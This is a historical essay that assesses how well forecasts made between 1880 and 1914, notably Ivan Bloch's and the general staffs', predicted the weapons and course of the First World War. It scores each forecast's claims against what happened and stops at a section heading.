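# What pre-1914 military technology forecasts got right and wrong

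## The weapons, the forecasters and how a forecast can be marked

Between about 1880 and 1914, soldiers and civilians in Europe and the United States tried to forecast how a series of new weapons would change war. They wrote their forecasts in army manuals, books full of statistics and magazine stories. The First World War (1914–1918) brought nearly all of those weapons into use at once, so historians can compare the forecasts with what happened.

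### The new weapons

Until the 1880s rifles and cannon fired with black powder, which makes thick white smoke. After a few volleys the smoke blocked the shooters' view of the enemy and showed the enemy where the shooters were. In 1884 the French chemist Paul Vieille produced a powder that gave off almost no smoke, and the French army hurried out a rifle to use it, according to HBSA's reference page *Lebel 1886 M93*. Calling the powder "smokeless" was a slight exaggeration, as Storz (2014) notes in *Rifles*, but riflemen could now see their targets and stay hidden while firing. By 1914 most armies had given up bright uniforms for drab ones.

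The Lebel was also a magazine rifle, which holds several cartridges so that the soldier need not reload after each shot. He works a bolt by hand to throw out the empty case and feed in the next round. The Lebel held eight cartridges but could not be refilled quickly; the typical rifle of 1914 held five. Smaller calibres gave these rifles more range and accuracy than their predecessors. Together these changes deepened what soldiers called the deadly zone, the ground an attacker must cross under the defender's fire. *Tomorrow's Army*, Echevarria's 1998 article on how armies of that period coped with new technology, puts its depth at more than 800 metres by 1900.

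Hiram Maxim, an American-born inventor, built the first automatic firearm in 1883. It used the energy of each shot to load and fire the next for as long as the gunner worked the trigger. 1914-1918-Online's *Machine Gun* (2015) gives a theoretical rate of fire of more than 500 rounds a minute and a usual combat rate of about 250, in bursts of ten to fifty. On a steady, adjustable mount, a gun firing at 600 metres or less could keep its stream of bullets below head height the whole way, so anyone walking across its path was likely to be hit.

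Field artillery changed just as much. The standard French field gun of the 1880s jumped back one or two metres when it fired, and the crew then had to aim it again. It typically fired one round every five minutes. Stevenson (2018), in *The Field Artillery Revolution and the European Military Balance, 1890-1914*, describes how French army engineers solved this problem with the 75-millimetre gun of 1897. Its barrel slid back more than a metre along a cradle while the wheels and sights stayed in place. A brake worked by fluid and compressed air absorbed the shock and pushed the barrel forward again. A field gun whose recoil mechanism lets it fire many rounds a minute without being re-aimed each time is called a quick-firing gun. Echevarria credits the French model with 20 to 30 rounds a minute. Since the carriage no longer jumped, the crew could keep working behind a steel shield. The gun also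 suited indirect fire, in which gunners use a map or an observer to hit a target they cannot see.

Historians disagree about how fast the other armies followed. Echevarria says every major European army owned a comparable gun by 1905. Stevenson, drawing on a closer study of the purchases, gives later dates: Germany finished re-equipping at the end of 1908, Austria-Hungary had rather few modern guns in 1914, and Italy had barely completed the change when it entered the war in 1915.

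A field gun fires its shell on a flat path, which is of little use against men in a trench. The Russians learned this in 1877–78 at the siege of Plevna, a Turkish-held town in Bulgaria, where their light guns could not destroy improvised earthworks. A howitzer fires its shell on a high arc, so it can reach men and works behind cover, though Storz (2014) notes in *Artillery* that it has a shorter range than a gun of the same calibre. Howitzers were an old weapon, but the modern ones had a French-style recoil brake, and Germany began issuing a light field howitzer with one in 1908.

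The petrol engine and the aeroplane came last and were still crude when the war began. Echevarria counts 142,000 motor vehicles in Europe and North America in 1908 and 1.5 million in 1913. The Wright brothers made their first powered flight at Kitty Hawk in December 1903. Aircraft flew reconnaissance in the first weeks of the war, but engines stayed weak throughout it. Showalter's *On the Road to Modern War* (2014) describes tanks as underpowered, aircraft as fragile and lorries as prone to breakdown, even late in the war.

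These inventions were also hard to forecast because they improved one another. Better traversing gear, cleaner-firing ammunition and field glasses with a wider view were minor improvements, but in Echevarria's account, together they made the machine gun deadly at longer ranges than anyone had expected.

### The forecasters and their purposes

The general staffs, the armies' permanent planning departments, had to forecast in order to write doctrine, the official teaching on how to fight. They rewrote it often; the French revised their infantry regulations five times between 1884 and 1914. A large body of military writers, many of them serving or retired officers, also read observers' reports from each war and argued in books and journals about how troops could still attack.

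Civilians also made forecasts. Ivan Bloch, a Polish banker, published a work of several volumes to persuade governments that a great war between them would be a ruinous stalemate. Novelists wrote for money, and some also wanted to raise an alarm. *The Battle of Dorking* (1871), by the British officer George Chesney, is a story about a successful invasion of England. In *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion of Lawrence Freedman's history of war forecasting, Schake names it among the works that writers have used to shake the establishment out of complacency.

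These purposes affect how we should read the results. A staff officer had to say what troops should do if war came in two or three years, with the weapons already in store or on order. A story-writer could be forty years early without harm. Bloch was arguing against war, which gave him reason to describe it at its worst.

### The war in outline

German armies entered Belgium and Luxembourg in the first days of August 1914, aiming to sweep round the French army and take Paris from behind. In September French and British troops pushed into a gap between two of those armies near the river Marne, and the Germans fell back. Each side then tried to get round the other's northern end until both reached the North Sea. By the winter, trenches ran from there to Switzerland, a front of some 750 kilometres according to Historial de la Grande Guerre's *Cartography of the front lines*. Krause (2015) writes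 in *Western Front* that well-supplied troops could often get into the enemy's front trenches but could hardly ever exploit their success. In Champagne in early 1915 the French had more than 200,000 men killed or wounded for an advance of three kilometres at best. Movement returned on 21 March 1918, when the Germans made the longest advance in the west since 1914, and from 8 August the Allies drove them back until the armistice of 11 November. 1914-1918-Online's *Hundred Days Offensive* (2014) puts combined Allied casualties in that last campaign at around 700,000. Showalter calls the fighting of 1918 "semi-mobile" because the Allies pushed the German front back without breaking through it. In the east the front moved much more, and the Germans made the largest sustained advance of the war there in 1915.

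### Marking a forecast

A forecast about a weapon usually combines several claims, and some can be right while others are wrong. A capability forecast covers whether a weapon will exist and what it will be able to do. A quantity forecast covers how many there will be, or how many an army will need, and when. A consequence forecast covers what the weapon will do to battles, wars or societies. It helps to separate effects on battle from effects on the war, since a writer can foresee trench warfare and still misjudge how long governments and peoples will tolerate it.

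A forecast can be split into four parts: capability, quantity and timing, effect on battle, and effect on the war. Each part is marked right, right in direction but wrong in size, wrong, or too vague to judge.

Much of this has a precedent in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Kott and Perconti took 81 statements about the weapons of 2020 from works of the 1990s and had ten senior US Army scientists judge them. The judges could give partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1, but most of their marks were 0 or 1. Kott and Perconti left out works that gave no date and phrases as vague as "growing role of information". They counted a weapon as real once someone had tested a finished system, put it on sale or fielded it on trial, whether or not any army had fought with it. They reasoned that the outbreak of a war depends on politics and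 should be forecast separately.

That rule is sensible for 2020, but it would excuse almost every forecaster before 1914. All the major armies had machine guns, so a test of existence alone would give the staffs full marks on the weapon and miss any error about how many they needed or how it would affect an attack. Because a great war followed, forecasts of the weapons' consequences can be judged too. Verdicts in words are also better than decimal scores, because an average of one score for a gun's rate of fire and another for the length of the war would be meaningless.

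Marking a forecast also requires a rule for timing. In a 2013 study reported by Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the stated year. A forecast made in 1900 for 1914 would pass if the event came between about 1910 and early 1918. That is too generous for weapons, since an army that got its guns in 1918 had already fought most of the war without them. Where a forecaster wrote only of "the next war", the fair due date for predictions about its opening battles is August 1914.

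Conditional forecasts are also hard to mark. Kott and Perconti turned "X may exist if research on Z goes well" into "X will exist". Much military teaching before 1914 took the form "the attack will succeed if", and removing the condition would mean marking a claim nobody had written. It is better to keep the condition and ask both whether armies could meet it and whether the attack succeeded when they did.

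Suppose a major had written this in 1900: "By 1914 every great army will have machine guns, ten to each thousand riflemen. Infantry will no longer be able to take a defended position. The next war will therefore end within a month, and the spirit of the troops will count for more than ever."

| Part | The major's claim | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Every great army will have machine guns | All the major armies had them in 1914 | Right |
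| Quantity and timing | Ten per thousand riflemen by 1914 | About two per thousand, by the average in Storz's *Rifles* | Right in direction, wrong in size |
| Effect on battle | Infantry cannot take a defended position | Infantry with enough artillery often took the front trenches, at great cost, and seldom got further | Right in direction, wrong in size |
| Effect on the war | It will end within a month | It lasted more than four years | Wrong |
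| Effect on the war | Spirit will count for more than ever | No event could have shown this to be false | Too vague to mark |

The major's second sentence was right and his third was wrong, so judging his forecast by either one alone would be misleading.

### Three traps

Hindsight is the hardest bias to avoid, because anyone who knows about the trenches will see signs of them in earlier wars. Echevarria argues that the signs were mixed at the time. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Japanese infantry attacked successfully many times when they had enough support from heavy artillery and machine guns, and an observer could reasonably conclude that attacks still worked. Echevarria was writing in a US Army journal against the view that soldiers of the period were simply stupid, so he had a case to make, but the Japanese attacks did succeed. As a civilian parallel, he points to the cars of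 around 1900, when the evidence favoured steam. Steam cars were cleaner, quieter and more powerful than their rivals, and petrol looked the least promising of the three types available. A forecaster who backed steam reasoned well but was wrong. Such a forecast is still marked wrong, but whether the error was foolish depends on what the forecaster could have known.

People remember the story that foresaw a real weapon and forget the ones in the same magazines about electric rifles, corrosive dewdrops and psychic mediums who could disrupt the brain. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022), written in defence of long-range forecasts about AI, takes up the economist Tyler Cowen's warning not to pick only "those who are famous because they got some big things right". Choosing the forecasters first and then marking everything they said avoids this bias. Karnofsky looked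 at whole sets of predictions by science-fiction writers and found that Isaac Asimov got about half right and Robert Heinlein about 35 per cent. The blogger Dan Luu used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing the names himself, and reached a harsher verdict, which *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* summarises as "overall quite bad".

Even with a complete list of forecasts, marking them takes judgement. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. The marks Karnofsky used count this as incorrect, but a reader objected, with some reason, since the first human went into space in 1961.

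Finally, a saying can be marked as a forecast only if there is a text of it from before the event, and some famous quotations have none. Erich von Falkenhayn, the German chief of staff, is supposed to have told the Kaiser in a memorandum at Christmas 1915 that he would "bleed France white" at Verdun. If genuine, this would be a remarkable consequence forecast, a plan for a battle of attrition written before the battle. Krause notes that no one has ever found the memorandum, and that the historian Paul Jankowski thinks Falkenhayn invented the idea afterwards to excuse a failure. Other well-known quotations are also unreliable. A careful reading of Erich Ludendorff's writings shows that his "black day" of the German army refers to several different days, and a dismissive remark about aeroplanes credited to the French general Ferdinand Foch is doubtful.

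## Bloch's forecast: entrenchment, stalemate and ruin

Ivan Bloch made his fortune as a banker and railway contractor in Russian-ruled Poland, then gave up finance and spent eight years on a six-volume study of future war. The London journalist W. T. Stead published the last volume, which summarises the rest, in English in 1899, prefaced by a long conversation with Bloch. Stead chose the title, *Is War Now Impossible?*, which suggests a broader claim than Bloch made. Bloch expected colonial campaigns to continue. He called war impossible only between the great alliances, with Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy on one side and France and Russia on the other.

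Bloch acknowledged that war might still break out. When Stead objected that the whole argument assumed people would fight, Bloch agreed that "impossible, except at the price of suicide" was perhaps better than "impossible" alone. His description of a great war and his belief that governments would therefore give war up need to be judged separately.

### From the rifle to the trench

Bloch thought the magazine rifle had changed war more than any other weapon. A soldier could fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870, and his bullets were dangerous at a mile or more. Older bullets arced over the heads of the men in between, so a soldier who misjudged the distance missed. The new bullets flew flat enough to hit a man anywhere in the first 660 yards, and Bloch expected rifles then under test to extend this to 1,210 yards. Cartridges were also lighter, so soldiers could carry more of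 them. A Russian soldier carried 84 in 1877 and 170 in the late 1890s, and Bloch expected 575 once armies adopted a calibre of 3 millimetres. They never did, and most standard rifles in 1914 had calibres between 6.5 and 8 millimetres.

Bloch thought smokeless powder's effect on soldiers' nerves mattered as much as its effect on their aim. Men on the march would see their neighbours drop, with no smoke to show where the shots came from. Often they would not hear the shots either, because the sound of a single rifle carried only about 900 yards. Attacking soldiers would clearly see what the fire was doing to the men around them.

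Soldiers under such fire have to dig trenches. A man in a trench shows only his head and hands, about an eighth of his height, so Bloch reckoned that he ran an eighth of the risk of the man walking towards him. Armies already issued digging tools to every division. Bloch told Stead that "everybody will be entrenched in the next war" and that the spade would be as necessary as the rifle.

Bloch was right on this point, but the western front of 1915 went further than he had forecast. When Stead asked whether every battlefield would come to resemble Sebastopol, the Crimean fortress that held out for almost a year in 1854–55, Bloch thought that was putting it too strongly.

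### A hundred men in a trench

Bloch gave Stead a calculation to show how a trench would affect an attack. If 400 attackers had to cross 300 yards of open ground to reach 100 men in a trench, the defenders would put 336 of them out of action. The remaining 64 would then have to fight a defending force that was almost intact. Bloch also said that an attacker needed to outnumber the defenders by about eight to one.

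The odds do not follow directly from the sum, because they depend on how losses grow with the size of the attack. If each defender can hit only so many men in the time, the trench stops 336 attackers however many come, and 436 are needed to bring a hundred to the parapet, which is odds of a little over four to one. If more bullets hit someone in a denser crowd, so that the fire always stops 84 per cent, the attacker needs 625 men, or a little over six to one. Bloch did not say which he assumed. Neither gives eight to one, which comes from a separate French estimate of what an attacker needs to reach the trench with equal numbers.

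Bloch's figures also assume very accurate shooting. He cites the Russian general Skugarevski, who calculated that defenders could let an equal force come within 220 yards and then destroy it with the six cartridges in each man's magazine. They would have to disable one man for every six shots in the middle of a battle. That is better than any rate Bloch reports for the wars of the nineteenth century, in which it took between about 8 and 164 shots.

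Better rifles would explain some of this, but Bloch's own evidence suggests a smaller effect than he assumed. A specialist named Gebler had rated rifles on a scale where the German Mauser of 1871 scored 100. The French and German rifles of the 1890s scored 433 and 474, and the American one scored 1,000. Bloch's one comparison from a real war came from Chile's civil war, where a company with modern rifles disabled 82 men and a company with old ones disabled 34. That is about two and a half times as many, while Gebler's scale would suggest four times or more.

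The calculation's most important omission is the attackers' fire. It assumes the hundred defenders shoot as calmly as if nobody were shooting at them. Soldiers planned to win fire superiority, meaning enough fire on the defenders to keep them from shooting effectively while the attackers advanced. If covering fire halves the defenders' shooting, and hits fall in proportion, 168 attackers are hit and 232 reach the trench, where they outnumber the defenders by more than two to one.

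Bloch expected the two sides' artillery to open fire at four or five miles and wreck each other, so that the infantry would have to advance without guns. He also argued that a man in a trench did not need to aim, because a bullet from a rifle held level on the parapet would hit whatever stood in its path for 660 yards. The argument about the guns failed in 1914–18 because batteries that fired from hidden positions survived and kept firing. The argument about unaimed rifle fire was better, and it helps explain why a few survivors of a bombardment could do so much damage. But men had to be at the parapet to fire, and heavy shelling drove them into their shelters.

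Bloch also considered night attacks. The Prussian general Janson proposed spreading an assault over two days. On the first, the troops would advance to the edge of the enemy's artillery range. After dark, small parties would creep forward and dig, and the main body would attack from their line the next day once its rifle fire had gained the upper hand. Bloch replied that few of these parties would find cover before dawn, and that the plan would work only if the defenders were already close to panic. Armies on the western front nevertheless adopted a very similar method, pushing their trenches forward at night until only a short rush remained.

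He also did not foresee that smoke might come back. He told Stead that smokeless powder had withdrawn the veil over the battlefield for ever. By 1918 gunners were firing smoke shells, and thick fog covered the German infantry on the morning of 21 March 1918.

### A hundred and sixteen times, or twelve

Bloch's numbers for artillery are even less firm. He told Stead that the French artillery was at least 116 times more deadly than the batteries of 1870. When Stead asked how that could be, Bloch said within a few sentences that a battery was twelve to fifteen times as powerful.

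Bloch got 116 by multiplying the growth in the number of French guns by the growth in the power of each, and the same method gave 42 for Germany. The lower figure, "twelve to fifteen", is for a single battery and comes from Langlois, a French artillery professor. Langlois judged in 1891 that each shot did five times as much damage as in 1870 and that guns fired two to two and a half times as fast. Multiplying those factors gives 10 to 12.5, so even the lower figure is a little high. If both figures were true, France would have needed eight to ten times as many guns as in 1870, but Bloch gave no evidence that it had them. Later in the same chapter he says that the power of artillery has grown forty times.

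Bloch multiplied the losses of 1870 by the growth in firepower and concluded that no army could be large enough to bear the result. He admitted that this calculation had only a "theoretical value". It assumes that soldiers would keep standing in the formations of 1870 while the guns improved, but his own chapter predicts that they would spread out and dig.

Another of Bloch's calculations has a simpler fault. Using statistics from a Prussian general, Rohne, he estimated what would happen to 10,000 men who advanced 2,200 yards under artillery fire. The guns would fire 1,450 rounds and scatter 275,000 bullets and fragments, of which 10,330 would hit somebody. Bloch concluded that every man might be struck. But if 10,330 hits fall at random on 10,000 men, many men are hit more than once and about 3,600 are not hit at all. An attack that lost almost two-thirds of its men would still fail, though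 the error shows Bloch's habit of turning a strong case into an absolute one.

### Battles that nobody wins

Bloch argued that entrenchment would lead to indecisive battles. Because digging is slow, battles would last for days. If an attacker tried to go round the end of a line, a small company with magazine rifles could hold him off until reinforcements came. A beaten army would fall back to the next prepared position, or dig a new one, and start again. Bloch counted more than five million men on each side, many of them reservists who had forgotten their training. He doubted that anyone could direct or feed armies that large, especially once sharpshooters had killed most of the officers.

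Bloch thought generals would at first attack in the old way. The slaughter would be so terrible that they would "abandon the attempt for ever", and the armies would then face each other while their countries weakened.

| Bloch's claim | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Every army will entrench | Trenches ran from the North Sea to Switzerland by the winter of 1914 | Right |
| Battles will last for days, often without a clear victor | The Somme lasted four and a half months and Verdun ten | Right in direction, wrong in size |
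| Infantry cannot cross the ground in front of a trench | Attackers with enough artillery often took the front line | Right in direction, wrong in size |
| Movements round the flank will fail | True in the west after the autumn of 1914; the Germans surrounded much of a Russian army at Tannenberg that August | Right in the west, wrong in the east |
| Armies will soon stop attacking | They attacked every year until the end | Wrong |
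| Ammunition will not run short | Every major army was short of shells within months | Wrong |
| The magazine rifle counts for more than the Maxim gun | Machine guns, and above all artillery, did more of the killing | Wrong |
| The day of the bayonet is over | Bayonets caused a tiny share of the wounds | Right |
| Disease will kill more men than battle | The reverse was true of the German, French and British armies | Wrong for those armies |
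| The war will last two years or more | It lasted more than four | Right |
| Neither side can beat the other in the field | The Allies drove the German army back from August 1918 | Right for four years, then wrong |

Bloch's most instructive error was his claim that the attacks would stop, because his whole argument led up to it. He expected slaughter to teach generals to stop attacking after "one or two experiences", but they learned to bring more guns instead. His forecast came closest to being fulfilled in the spring of 1917, when soldiers in dozens of French divisions refused to go on attacking after a failed offensive, although most of them still held their trenches. The French command scaled down its attacks for the rest of that year and resumed larger ones in 1918.

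Bloch's reasons for expecting stalemate fit the war better than his famous calculation that attackers would not reach the trench. On the western front, attackers often reached it but could get no further, because the defenders brought up reserves and dug a new line behind the old one. Bloch had described this too, in his remarks on reinforcements and on the beaten army that entrenches again.

Stead showed more foresight about ammunition than Bloch did. He suggested that with such rapid fire the armies would empty their magazines, and that whichever side ran out first would be at the other's mercy. Bloch answered that there was always plenty of powder and shot.

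Bloch ranked the rifle above the Maxim machine gun because, he said, the magazine rifle had been the deciding factor at Omdurman, the 1898 battle in which a British and Egyptian army destroyed a much larger Sudanese one. The trench in his model holds a hundred riflemen and no machine gun, so in that respect he understated how strong the defence would be.

### Famine, bankruptcy and revolution

Bloch considered the economic obstacle by far the most serious. He put the cost of keeping one soldier in the field at ten francs, or eight shillings, a day. For ten million men that came to £4 million a day and £1,460 million a year, more than the combined cost of all the wars in Europe between 1815 and 1878. He expected governments to find it hard to borrow such sums, because war would cut the price of their bonds by a quarter to a half. They would have to force loans on their citizens and print money,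 and prices would rise sharply.

Bloch underestimated how much a war would cost. By 1916 Britain alone was spending more than £4 million a day, though that figure covered munitions and loans to allies as well as the soldiers' keep. The cost also had less effect on the fighting than he expected. Governments borrowed from their own citizens, printed money and bought on credit in the United States, and none of them stopped fighting because the money had run out. Stead had rightly objected that bankrupt states had won wars before. The financial damage came later and unevenly. Russia's new government repudiated its debts in 1918, and the German currency collapsed in 1923.

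The other half of Bloch's argument was about food. He said Germany could feed itself for only about nine months of the year, even with every farm worker in the fields, and mobilisation would take at least half of the able-bodied workers off the land. Trains needed for soldiers would not be carrying grain to the towns. He expected hunger to come first in the industrial districts, which grew no food and voted Socialist, and revolution to follow. He calculated for each country how many days a year its people would go without bread if they had only home-grown wheat, barley and rye. The table compares his figures for 1894–95 with what happened.

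| Country | Days short of grain | Outcome in the war |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 274 | Food rationing in 1918; the state held |
| Germany | 102 | Severe hunger from the winter of 1916–17; revolution in November 1918 |
| Italy | 75 | Bread riots in Turin in August 1917; the state held |
| France | 36 | Strikes and army mutinies in 1917; the state held |
| Austria-Hungary | 7 (figure for Austria) | Hunger and mass strikes in January 1918; the empire broke up that autumn |
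| Russia | None (a surplus) | Bread protests in Petrograd; the Tsar fell in March 1917 |

Anyone using Bloch's food figures to predict which states would collapse would have ranked them almost backwards. The two states closest to feeding themselves collapsed, while Britain, the most dependent on imports, did not. Bloch calculated the shortages as if every country's imports would stop, but the British navy kept the sea open to Britain, France and Italy and closed it to Germany and Austria-Hungary. He had said that any fleet short of supremacy was worthless and that England's position depended on command of the sea, but he gave sea power almost no weight in a continental war.

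Bloch's larger mistake was about Russia. He told Stead that Russia exported four million tons of grain a year, and that if war stopped the trade its people would be more in danger of glut than of scarcity. Russia had the grain, but not enough reached the cities, because the railways were overloaded and peasants had little reason to sell for money that bought less each month. Bloch had described this same breakdown of distribution well for Germany and France. He was right about how hunger would lead to revolution and that it would start in an industrial city, but he was wrong about Russia, the country he knew best. He warned that Russia's backwardness made it especially unwise to risk the strain of war, but still thought the country "practically" invulnerable.

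It is harder to say whether hunger also decided Germany's defeat. Hunger had worn the country down and made a fifth winter of war hard to imagine, but it combined with defeat in the field. The German army was already retreating, and its commanders had pressed the government to seek an armistice, before the revolution broke out. This order of events does not quite support the British strategist J. F. C. Fuller, who later wrote, in a passage quoted by History Today's *The Man Who Predicted the Great War*, that famine was the ultimate arbiter, as Bloch had foretold.

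Bloch's forecast of ruin was partly right. Three of the six states collapsed, a remarkable thing to have predicted in the 1890s. But he had also said that war would break up society even in the victorious countries, and it did not in Britain or France.

Bloch was narrowly wrong on a minor point, the time of year a great war would begin. He assured Stead that it would not start until farmers had gathered the harvest. In August 1914 much of the harvest was still in the fields, and the French prime minister had to appeal to rural women to bring it in.

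### What British soldiers made of it

The war between Britain and the Boer republics began in October 1899, a few months after the English edition came out. Boer riflemen in well-hidden trenches beat back several British frontal attacks. An editorial in Stead's own *Review of Reviews* said the campaign had confirmed many of Bloch's conclusions, according to its index entry in Science in the Nineteenth-Century Periodical, *The Topic of the Month. The War in South Africa*. Because Stead ran the magazine, its judgement was hardly independent.

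On 24 June 1901 Bloch presented a paper to the Royal United Service Institution, the British officers' discussion society in London. It was so long that debating it took two more meetings. According to History Today, he pointed out that the Boers had bombarded Ladysmith for four months but caused only 250 casualties among the entrenched British. The Boers at Paardeberg, in deep, narrow trenches, had likewise lost only 179 men to British shells and rifles.

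Paardeberg was an awkward example for Bloch, since the Boers there surrendered. Their trenches had protected them from fire, but British troops had surrounded them. Bloch replied that armies would have no such opportunity to surround an enemy in Europe, because fortifications covered its frontiers. He was right about the western front after 1914, although trenches did more than the frontier forts to prevent encirclement.

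Colonel Downing, a gunner, gave the best reply. He said that artillery supporting an attack had to keep down the defenders' fire, and could do so without causing losses. The chairman, Major General Maurice, made the same point more crudely, saying that shutting men up like rats in a hole was about as good as killing them. Bloch's arithmetic leaves out this effect. The British had recognised it, but had less idea of how many guns and shells it would take. A cavalryman complained that Bloch had "wiped the floor" with his branch, and saw a great future for cavalry. A general of engineers dismissed the lecture as namby-pamby humanitarianism. Admiral Fremantle doubted, correctly, that heavy casualties would ever put an end to war.

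Other soldiers thought the book was doing harm. Colonel Maude, writing in the *National Review*, blamed it for Britain's humiliations in South Africa. *The Corruption of Our Army* (1901), in New Zealand's Timaru Herald, summarised his argument that newspapers had filled the troops' heads with Bloch's theories about avoiding losses and given the army "a fit of nerves". As an example, Maude cited a British brigade of 3,000 men held up by 300 Boers. Bloch's rule does not explain this failure, since he thought eight attackers to each defender would be enough and the brigade had ten. One anecdote proves little, but Maude's view that soldiers must learn to bear losses persisted long afterwards.

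Lord Roberts, the commander-in-chief, took a more practical line. The Evening Star's *War Notes from London* reports a speech of July 1901 in which he said that troops in the old close formations would be courting death in the open within 2,500 yards of enemy riflemen. Even a loose line, he thought, would find it very difficult to advance without powerful supporting fire from one flank or the other. He had seen a force smaller than Wellington's at Waterloo spread over more than twenty miles, whereas Wellington's had held about three. Roberts accepted most of Bloch's premises and concluded from them that the army should shoot better and spread out.

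Bloch also answered his critics in the *National Review*. The Alexandra Herald and Central Otago Gazette's *The Experts in War* (1903) prints an extract in which he says that military training is hostile to original thought and that most "experienced" officers had fought only poorly armed tribesmen. He adds that both rifles and artillery had become a hundred times more powerful, one of several figures he gave for the increase. His criticism of officers was unfair to his own sources, since Langlois, Rohne, Janson and Skugarevski were all soldiers. By his own account, a council of Russian officers had reported that his book, despite its mistakes, should go to every staff officer.

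Bloch died in January 1902. The Spectator (1902) conceded that he had probably impressed on statesmen how ruinous great wars were, but thought the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 was enough to answer his theories. If France and Germany could fight to a decision, it reasoned, so could others. This argument was weak, because Bloch's whole case was that weapons had changed since 1870.

The Russo-Japanese War did more damage to the credibility of Bloch's forecast. In 1906 a Captain Nash wrote in the artillery's journal that people had called frontal attacks impossible after the war in South Africa, but that in this latest war the offensive had always succeeded. Between the world wars, the military writer Basil Liddell Hart drew the opposite lesson from the same fighting. History Today quotes him as surprised only that so few had believed Bloch.

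Echevarria finds little difference between the battlefield Bloch predicted and the one described in professional military journals. Officers also expected deep killing zones, entrenched armies and battles like sieges. But they disagreed with Bloch's conclusion, because they thought that national hatred and ambition would cause wars whatever the cost, and that an attacker with enough fire could still cross the killing zone.

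## The staffs' forecast: superior fire and morale would carry the attack

The officers who agreed with Bloch about the deadly zone also had a plan for crossing it. According to Echevarria, by 1900 the area in which troops in close formation could not survive reached nearly three times as far as the deadly zone. The officers meant to spread the infantry out, bring it forward in short rushes, shoot at the defenders until they could no longer shoot back effectively, and then charge. The armies of Germany, France, Britain and the United States all taught some version of this plan.

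### The attack in stages

Balck's *Tactics* (1911) gives an unusually full account of how such an attack should go. Balck was a German colonel, and an American lieutenant translated his textbook for the US Army's schools.

On open ground the attacking columns split up four or five kilometres from the enemy. A line of skirmishers went ahead, spaced so widely that they made a poor target. The men walked for as long as they could and held their fire, because attackers who began shooting at long range seldom reached short range. Within about 1,000 metres they needed covering fire, so one group ran while its neighbours shot. *Infantry Doctrine-6*, a modern account of German infantry training, puts a typical rush at about 50 metres. Supporting troops came up to fill the gaps, and the firing line grew denser as it got closer.

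Balck expected the exchange of fire that followed to last for hours. The attacker had to make up for the defenders' trenches with more rifles, better shooting and artillery. Balck thought this possible because the attacker needed fire superiority at only one point, while the defender did not know where the attack would come and had to man his whole line. This argument grew weaker as the range of weapons increased, because defenders on either side of the chosen point could also fire on the attackers. Balck himself warned that a battalion charging alone would usually draw fire from much of the enemy line and fail.

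The commander also had to judge when he had won the exchange of fire. A lull in the defenders' fire proved little, because their officers might have ordered it. Balck trusted only the sight of men leaving the trench while their leaders tried to keep them there. If the attackers charged before their fire had taken effect, the attack was "sure to fail".

Even a well-timed charge was vulnerable near the end, because gunners had to stop firing shells that burst in the air once their own infantry came within 300 metres of the enemy, and shells that burst on impact at 150 metres. For the last stretch, Balck wanted the charging men to shoot as they ran, only to keep the defenders' heads down. Japanese infantry in Manchuria asked their gunners to keep firing until they were in the trench. They accepted that some shells would hit them, because undisturbed defenders would kill many more.

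Ferdinand Foch, who taught at the French staff college in the 1890s, used simple arithmetic to argue that any improvement in firearms must favour the attack. If 2,000 attackers face 1,000 defenders and every rifle fires one round a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more rounds a minute than the defenders. If every rifle fires ten rounds a minute, the attackers fire 10,000 more.

The sum leaves out how hard each side is to hit. If a man behind a parapet is half as easy to hit as a man lying in the open, the attackers' 20,000 bullets do no more harm than the defenders' 10,000. If he is an eighth as easy to hit, which was Bloch's figure for a man in a trench compared with a man walking, the defenders do four times as much harm as the attackers. Faster rifles on both sides would bring the result sooner but would not change these ratios, which depend on numbers and cover.

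### The drill regulations

The German infantry regulations of 1888 made the skirmish line the main fighting formation and left much to junior commanders. The Japanese army that fought in Manchuria had trained on these regulations. According to *Infantry Doctrine-5*, the manual of 29 May 1906 revised this teaching without replacing it, putting more stress on fire superiority and cover and requiring even attackers to dig in while the two sides exchanged rifle fire.

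The 1906 manual also no longer required infantry to wait until the artillery had gained the upper hand before attacking. Balck approved, because he thought the Russians at Plevna and the British in South Africa had wasted their shells on long bombardments. The change made sense if guns and infantry worked closely together, but otherwise the infantry would advance against defenders whom nobody had suppressed.

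French teaching changed more. According to *Tulta päin!*, Jouko's Finnish study of French military thought, the regulations of 1875 abandoned attacks in columns, and those of 1883 acknowledged that frontal attacks might fail and should be combined with a flank attack. Under the regulations of December 1904, written after the Boer War, infantry advanced in small groups that covered one another with fire.

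After that the emphasis moved towards speed and will. In 1911 Colonel Louis de Grandmaison, head of the general staff's operations bureau, told staff officers in two lectures that rashness was the best protection in an attack. He wanted commanders to strike at once and force the enemy to react, instead of using time and troops to guard against surprise. The regulations of October 1913 for large formations made the offensive the only law, and the infantry regulations of April 1914 heavily stressed closing with the bayonet. Echevarria still counts the French rules among those that taught open order, short rushes and concentrated fire. However, a commander who followed Grandmaison's advice had less time to use these techniques.

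The French also trusted their field gun to provide the fire. Cosson (2014), in *Pre-war Military Planning (France)*, calculates that a battery of four 75-millimetre guns could put 24 to 32 shells on a target area in one sudden burst. He thinks this gave the infantry "a sort of permit to insane boldness". Sanders (2026), in *The Men Who Brought the Doctrine of the Offensive à Outrance*, describes the French officers behind the doctrine as experienced men who studied past wars, debated the options and came close to consensus.

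Before the Boer War, the British expected their fire to leave the enemy trench empty or weakly held by the time of the final charge. The war ended that expectation, and Risio attributes the reform of British doctrine and training between 1899 and 1914 to the war's tactical lessons. The Field Service Regulations of 1909 still made the assault the climax of the attack, and required superiority of fire before it. British regular infantry practised until they could fire fifteen aimed rounds a minute.

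Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German general staff until the end of 1905, accepted that modern rifles caused very heavy losses in frontal attacks, and wanted to direct the main attack against the enemy's flanks and rear. In a 1909 article he argued that a long war was impossible for nations that depended on uninterrupted trade and industry. He concluded that armies would have to win quickly, whereas Bloch had concluded from nearly the same premise that governments would have to give up war.

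Friedrich von Bernhardi, a German cavalry general who wrote a widely read book on modern war, thought Schlieffen relied too much on outflanking the enemy and that armies must also be able to break through. He granted that the defender had the advantage in a fight between two lines of riflemen, but believed the attacker gained more in the war as a whole by choosing the time and place.

### Getting conscripts forward

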